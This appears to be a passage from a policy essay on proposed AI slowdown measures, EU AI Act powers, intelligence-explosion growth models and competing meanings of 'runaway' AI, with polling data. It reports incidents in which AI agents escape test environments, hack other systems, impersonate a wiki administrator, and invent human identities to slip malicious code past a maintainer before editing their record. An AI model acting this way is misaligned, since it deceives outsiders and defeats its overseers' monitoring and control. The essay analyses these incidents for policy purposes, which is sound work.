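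Staff might also cram before the meeting. Short notice makes this harder, and auditors are supposed to ask what people understood when they approved the work. Even cramming would teach the team something about its code. A more serious problem is that a team could pass by perfectly explaining a dangerous experiment, since understanding the work doesn't make it safe.

Nobody has tried comprehension audits at a frontier developer. The proposed pilot would involve at least 22 audits over three months and would not require the company to stop anything. It could show what the audits cost and whether two auditors agree on a grade, but not whether a developer would accept a failed audit in the week of a major launch, when slowing down would matter most.

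### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has legal powers that the voluntary schemes lack. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

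On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, because their agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

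The AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. But Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from their development. The exemption looks strongest for a model that a company never sells, and weaker if the company later puts the model on the European market, because the tests were then part of making a product. Until the Commission or a court settles the point, a developer can't be sure which of its experiments are exempt.

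The Commission also has to learn of an incident before it can respond. Article 55 requires these providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that the duty depends on one definition whose scope is uncertain. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. A break-in that did little damage might not count, even if it revealed that a company had lost control of its agents.

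Restricting market access is a powerful threat against a company that wants European customers, but it does little to stop the company from using the model for its own research in California. A fine could discourage that use only if the Act covers the research.

### What reaches everyday delegation

The last column of the table separates frontier development from the everyday work that ordinary organisations hand to AI.

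| Measure | What it slows | Trigger | Who checks | How it could fail | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | A new model's work on its successors | Training ends | Anthropic | Small steps, or work relabelled as safety | Frontier |
| Postponed training | The next model | Company's judgement | Anthropic | More computing power makes up the time | Frontier |
| Compute floors | Capabilities research | A law, or full automation of coding | Auditors inside the company | Customers pass training data back | Frontier, but may speed up everyday use |
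| Nine-month lag | AI's contribution to AI research | The same | Auditors inside the company | Research disguised as other work | Frontier |
| Incident pause | Training and testing | An alert that staff can't dismiss | OpenAI | Nobody notices the misbehaviour | Frontier |
| Withheld release | Customers' access to a new model | Failed tests or weak safeguards | The developer | Staff use it anyway | Mainly frontier, everyday indirectly |
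| White House accord | Nothing directly | None | Outside auditor and board | No legal penalty | Frontier |
| Comprehension audit | Work that nobody can explain | A failed audit | Outside auditors | Too few audits, or managers ignore them | Frontier, with possible everyday use |
| EU powers | Sales in the EU | A breach of the AI Act | European Commission | Research exemption, unreported incidents | Mainly frontier |

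A company that lets an existing agent merge code without review could keep doing so under all of these measures. Withholding a new model might at most delay the company's next step.

Compute floors could even speed up delegation. In Gan's scenario, customers normally get 45% of a developer's computing power. A floor of 70% would give them 56% more, and a pause that reserved everything for customers would more than double their share. Developers would need to find buyers for the extra computing power, probably by cutting prices or encouraging people to run more agents for longer. A government that adopted such a rule to reduce the risk from new models might want to tighten the rules on human review at the same time.

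The comprehension audit is the easiest of these measures to adapt for ordinary companies. A bank could pick two merged changes a month, ask the programmers responsible to explain them without AI, and suspend further agent work on that part of the system if they couldn't. The full version would be too expensive for most firms, since the proposed pilot allows roughly 45 hours of an auditor's time for each audit, compared with six hours for the people being questioned. A senior engineer from another team who already knows the bank's systems could prepare much faster, but may also be more reluctant to fail a colleague.

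## What "runaway" means in the policy debate

"Runaway" AI has at least four meanings in the policy debate, and evidence for one may be no evidence for the others. People use the word for both agents that escape from a test and an arms race, though a waiting period would do little about escapes and better containment would do little about an arms race.

| Meaning | What would confirm it | What would count against it | Remedies that fit |
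|---|---|---|---|
| **Feedback loop:** AI speeds up the making of better AI | Progress keeps accelerating while a developer's computing power and staff stay the same | Progress slows once those stop growing | Waiting periods, limits on computing power |
| **Loss of control:** a system acts outside its operators' control | Operators don't notice what it does, or can't stop it | Somebody authorised the action, or a stop order works at once | Containment, monitoring, incident pauses |
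| **Unstoppable race:** competitors can't stop even if they want to | Companies or countries try to slow down and fail | One slows for a long time and keeps its position, or all agree and comply | Laws, international agreements |
| **Fast adoption:** people take up AI quickly | Use grows faster than it did for earlier technologies | Use grows at an ordinary rate | Human review, staged introduction |

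### A feedback loop

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, and the feedback loop would produce an "intelligence explosion". People would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted on Bookmate). Good therefore treated the explosion and the loss of control as separate possibilities.

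Economists express the loop as an equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*ᵏ

*A* is the quality of AI software, for example how much a developer can do with a fixed amount of computing power, and *t* is time. The exponent *k* measures how strongly better software helps people or machines improve it further.

If *k* is below 1, the software keeps improving, but its percentage growth rate falls. If *k* is 1, growth is exponential, with doublings at regular intervals. If *k* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings occur before a fixed date. For example, if *k* = 2 and *A* starts at 1, then *A* = 1/(1 − *t*). *A* reaches 2 at *t* = 0.5, 10 at *t* = 0.9 and 100 at *t* = 0.99, but has no finite value at *t* = 1.

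Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that a model in which software becomes infinitely good at a fixed date must stop fitting reality before that date, because real software can't become infinitely good. The model may still fit well over an enormous rise in capability before it fails.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates the exponent *k* for a future in which AI does all the research. In that case *k* = 1 + *λ* − *β*, where *λ* measures how much extra researchers speed up progress and *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Past estimates average 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*, so *k* is 1.39. If the first doubling of software quality took 4.5 months, roughly the current pace by one measure, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half.

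The past estimates come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Ho and Whitfill point out a serious gap in these estimates, which leave out the computing power that researchers need for experiments and that millions of AI researchers would have to share. In one version of their model, computing power accounts for about two-thirds of the research input. If its supply is fixed, additional AI researchers have only a third of the effect, and the same averages give a *k* of about 0.46.

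| *k* | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 4.5 months | 20 months | 11 years | 34 years |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.75 years |
| 1.39 | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 12 days | 1.5 years |

Ten doublings would make software about 1,000 times better. The top row is not a forecast, because developers keep buying more computing power, but the table shows how much the outcome depends on whether computing power is a bottleneck. The evidence on that is mixed.

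Even without the correction for computing power, the estimates are very uncertain. Economists usually report the ratio of *λ* to *β*, which is above 1 exactly when *k* is. For language models, the 90% range is about 1.1 to 3.2, but for computer vision and reinforcement learning the ranges extend well below 1. These estimates measure research effort by the number of published papers, which misses ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields. Ho and Whitfill's other method uses OpenAI's spending and staff numbers, and their inputs give a ratio of about 0.96.

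Past data also come from years when computing power and software improved together, so some of the apparent software gains may be due to computing power. Economists have tested this kind of model on inputs that grow by a few percent a year, not on a research workforce that grows a hundredfold.

Ord adds that growth can only increase without bound as a fixed date approaches if the time each round of improvement takes shrinks towards zero. Training a frontier model can take three months or more. If that time can't fall, AI could still improve extremely fast, but it would not go through endless doublings before a fixed date, as it does in the equation. Developers can avoid part of this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one.

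METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled doesn't show whether *k* is above or below 1, because a one-off speed-up is possible in either case. We also can't infer much about *k* from the 26% of research that Claude leads, because the easiest improvements may come first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) notes that many observers think AI has made only the easiest improvements so far.

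A *k* below 1 for software would not rule out an explosion by other routes. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, also count feedback from other kinds of research and from the extra money that growth provides. In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to an explosion within six years, though this result depends on the values they chose.

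Companies could produce better evidence. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing how much they improve the software. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. For now, the data can't show that *k* is above 1, but it isn't safe to assume that it is below 1. METR (2026) concludes that it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. It also avoids "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term, because some people use it for any feedback and others only for feedback strong enough to cause an explosion.

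### A system outside its operators' control

In *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, an explainer for the Associated Press, Veiga (2026) writes that an AI agent "goes rogue" when it acts beyond the task it was given. This broad definition covers a university chatbot that Anna August (2026) describes auditing in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*. The chatbot was supposed to answer general questions but had started opening students' personal records. It had exceeded its task, but the engineers were able to see what it had done in the access logs and fix the problem.

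Operators have less control over a system if they don't know what it is doing, and none if they know but can't stop it. The attack on Hugging Face meets the first condition, since OpenAI missed its agents' unauthorised communication for about two months. Chan and colleagues cite the attack as an example of agents getting round containment. The more frightening case is a lasting network of agents on machines their developer doesn't run, which Chan and colleagues say more capable systems might create.

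Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), by Glyn Moody, describes two other incidents. In one, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. They posed as an administrator by using the person's username with one Latin letter swapped for a Cyrillic one. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before the public did.

In the other case, an agent in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute invented several human identities to get malicious code into a public software project. It persuaded a real maintainer to approve the code, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The agent's use of Tor, a tool for hiding the origin of internet traffic, set off the institute's security alert. This is evidence of partial control, because the monitoring worked, but only after the agent had deceived someone outside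 the test.

Moody objects to calling any of this "rogue", which he considers an unhelpful anthropomorphism that is "great for clickbait headlines" and obscures more important issues. For example, Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that an OpenAI agent "went rogue" and recruited others into "a rogue community". That sentence omits that OpenAI had designed the test, chosen its safeguards and failed to notice the breach.

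Moody's objection is strongest when "rogue" replaces an account of what people did, but it is less convincing as a reason to avoid all language about purpose. The agent in the UK test adopted false names and changed its story when challenged, and "software fault" would describe that poorly.

### A race nobody can stop

The 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause said that AI developers were "locked in an out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control". The letter makes one claim about companies and another about machines, and either could be true without the other. A company with no rivals could build a system it can't control, and rivals could race to build systems they can control perfectly.

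The idea that technology has escaped human direction is much older. Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, examined it in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). In his account, people reorganise their work and institutions to suit a technology, and may end up adjusting their goals to what it does well. He called this "reverse adaptation", and he didn't think it meant that machines had a will of their own. The company that doubled its developers' output did something similar when it began to approve some changes automatically so that review could keep up with the code it was meant to check.

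Winner's account explains how a process can feel unstoppable even though people make every decision in it. It also suggests testing this by finding someone with the power to stop the process and seeing what happens when they use it. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) offers some evidence that a leading developer can stop for a while. It reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had braked development over safety concerns and resumed after adding safeguards.

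Those stops were short, so neither company tested whether it could stay out of the race for a year. Competition may still make a long stop too damaging for any one company, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But even if no single company can leave the race, that doesn't mean nobody can slow it. The AI Futures Project thinks people can't prevent superintelligence, yet it proposes delaying it until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

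### Adoption that is merely fast

Sometimes "runaway" means only that a product is spreading quickly. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI updated its chatbot Grok on the social network X, and Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". The company took Grok down briefly, then restored it. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* uses the episode to dispute the prediction that organisations will adopt AI slowly where mistakes matter, and says that millions of people kept treating Grok as an oracle.

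The Grok case is good evidence that a company will deploy an AI system carelessly and that users may not mind. It does little to show that AI has escaped control, because the company chose when to withdraw Grok and when to restore it. A chatbot's popularity also doesn't show how quickly hospitals or power stations will adopt AI.

Speed alone isn't a fault. A useful medicine may spread faster than a dangerous one, and doctors can stop prescribing either. Evidence that organisations no longer have the staff, skills or equipment to return to working without AI would be more informative than user numbers.

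People also use "runaway" when discussing AI regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor, as quoted by the AI Futures Project, mention concerns that existing regulation of high-risk AI may lead to "runaway bureaucracy".

### How speakers move between the meanings

Sanders told reporters in the spring of 2026 that "we're building a runaway train here" (The Hill, 2026). Spiegelstuff's *Bernie takes on AI* (2026) has a longer quotation, in which he says the train is moving at "rapidly expanding acceleration" and nobody knows where it will end up. This image of acceleration without control could describe a feedback loop or an industry that is growing fast without a plan.

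This vagueness helps Sanders, because people who worry about jobs, extinction or electricity bills can all support stopping the same train. It also makes his proposals easier to attack. In *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) said that Sanders was treating separate problems as one. The train metaphor isn't itself a reason for a pause, though Sanders may have good ones.

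*Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026), a September statement by state lawmakers, moves from competition to loss of control. It begins with labs that "race to create ever more powerful AI systems" and then turns to agents "scheming on how to cheat tests". Competition may have made the companies careless, but the statement's opening doesn't establish that.

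Critics of AI safety can benefit from a similar move. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* describes its opponents as fearing a sharp transition to "runaway superintelligence", after which AI systems may escape human control. It compares this to science fiction and argues that people can't ban something that doesn't exist. That may be a fair reply to some campaigners, but it doesn't address worries about control today, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not superintelligent.

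A speaker can legitimately connect two meanings of "runaway" by explaining the connection. Anthropic says that full recursive self-improvement "might increase the risks of humans losing control", because monitoring and securing a system matter more if it builds its successors. Kokotajlo (2026) argues in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that OpenAI and Anthropic are racing, so they automate their research, and people then have to rely on explanations written by AI to know what is going on. Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, guesses that there is about a 50% chance of automated research by the end of 2028. Others can check parts of this argument, for example with a comprehension audit that tests whether researchers still understand the work without the AI's help.

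### "Unstoppable" and "race"

Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, argues against strict rules on the grounds that nothing can stop AI, so a law that tries to is pointless. His office's *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* says that "no amount of regulation will stop AI development", and then that slowing innovation will let China write the rules for the next century. The first claim implies that regulation is powerless, while the second assumes that it could slow the United States enough to lose the lead. Both can be true if the first is about the whole world and the second about one country. But then American developers can be stopped, and the argument against strict rules is really about what China would do.

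MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Tech Leaders Warn About Superintelligence but Can’t Slow the Race* similarly says that the forces behind rapid progress make slowing down "almost impossible". Such statements help AI companies, whether or not the writers intend it, because a company doesn't have to explain why it continues if people believe it can't stop.

In her *Noema* magazine essay, August argues that a pause "most likely will not come" because no company or country can risk stopping first. She treats this as a reason for more oversight, and asks governments to require registration of frontier models before deployment, incident reports by a fixed legal deadline, and independent audits that include test environments. None of these measures requires anyone to slow down, and a country can adopt them without waiting for its rivals. They would still be useful if a pause did come.

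But rivals who can't risk stopping first can still agree to stop together, and the registration and audits that August wants would make such an agreement easier to verify. The word "unstoppable" in the headline also doesn't suit the essay, because the proposals assume that governments can make AI companies do things they don't want to do.

Both sides of the debate use the word "race". Trump uses it to argue for speed, while OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, used it to argue for restraint, writing that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" given the stakes (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). In his September essay, Amodei warns of a "race to the bottom", but Anthropic also talks of a "race to the top", which lets the company present its competing as part of the solution.

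Even supporters of stronger safety measures often accept that there is a race to win. The full headline of PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) adds "without losing race to China". This may reassure voters, but it makes safety sound acceptable only if it causes no delay. Someone who thinks a lead is worthless if the winner can't control the system would have to reject that condition.

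Good, who described an intelligence explosion, also wrote that human survival depended on the "early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). So the image of a process that feeds on itself isn't on its own an argument for slowing down.

### What framing experiments and polls measured

Experiments on metaphors suggest that words like "runaway" can influence opinion, but not reliably. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave people a report on crime in an imaginary city. Those who read that crime was a "beast" were more likely to favour tougher policing than those who read that it was a "virus". Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) ran follow-up experiments and did not find the effect.

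In another experiment, describing a "war" against climate change made people see more urgency and risk than describing a "race" against it (Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau, 2017). None of these experiments tested the word "runaway" or involved AI, so they are weak evidence about how much the word changes people's views of a slowdown.

Polls give a clearer picture of what Americans want, although their questions differ. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September survey in which AP-NORC, a polling centre, asked 2,140 adults about the speed of AI development in the United States. Of those surveyed, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was about right, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was developing too quickly.

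The question doesn't distinguish between capability and adoption. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) spoke to a truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He could want slower adoption without caring how soon Anthropic trains its next model, so the 64% can't count as support for a waiting period.

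About eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Respondents didn't have to choose between the two, so the poll doesn't show how many would accept a Chinese lead in return for more control. It does suggest that warnings about losing control of AI appeal to more people than calls to win a race.

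Other polls produced larger or smaller majorities with different questions:

- **A choice with costs.** In the 2025 Axios Harris 100 poll, 77% wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if this delays breakthroughs. The other 23% preferred speed, even at the price of mistakes. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) gives no middle option, which probably enlarged the majority.
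- **Too fast.** 71% said AI was moving too fast in an Economist/YouGov poll in May 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).
- **Faster than expected.** Only a slight majority said this in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Someone can be surprised by the pace and still welcome it.
- **Regulation.** In August 2026, 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Neither answer mentions speed.

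The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm if developed "without proper safeguards". That condition makes agreement easier, because even people who trust current safeguards can agree. The institute campaigns for restrictions, which is a reason to read its wording especially carefully.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Those answers fit pacing better than a ban, but they don't show who people think should set the pace. In a Fox News poll, men and voters over 65 preferred Congress for that role, while women and younger voters preferred that the industry monitor itself.

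### Loss of control or a convenient excuse

There is a reasonable case for using "runaway" as a warning. OpenAI's agents planned an attack that nobody had asked for, and the company learned of it late. If people describe this only as a series of management decisions, they may miss what was new about it. Badly maintained machinery can also fail dangerously, but it doesn't recruit other machines or falsify its own readings. The word can also prompt people to prepare for a feedback loop before there is proof of one, which may be the only time they can.

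The case against the word "runaway" is that it can make companies' decisions look like events nobody controls. People at OpenAI decided how to isolate the agents and when to tell the public about the wiki. Managers set the target to double output, and Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code.

"Runaway" also leaves out harm that people cause on purpose. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more worried about people who use AI to oppress, hurt and kill others. In those cases the AI may do what its operator wants, and better control over it would make the operator more dangerous.

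An AI system can act on its own in an incident, and its makers can still be responsible for what happened. Hale (2026) took the headline *'Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping'* from the debate among US lawmakers over AI safeguards. Winner discussed Mary Shelley's novel in 1977 and thought Frankenstein's great failing was to abandon what he had made. In the story, the creature acts on its own, but its maker is still responsible for having left it.

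The criticism seems more important in policymaking, because laws apply to people and companies. For a legislator, "OpenAI's agents attacked another company on their own initiative, after OpenAI had missed their unauthorised communication" is a more useful description than "the agents went rogue". The longer description still conveys a loss of control, and identifies the company that has to improve its monitoring.
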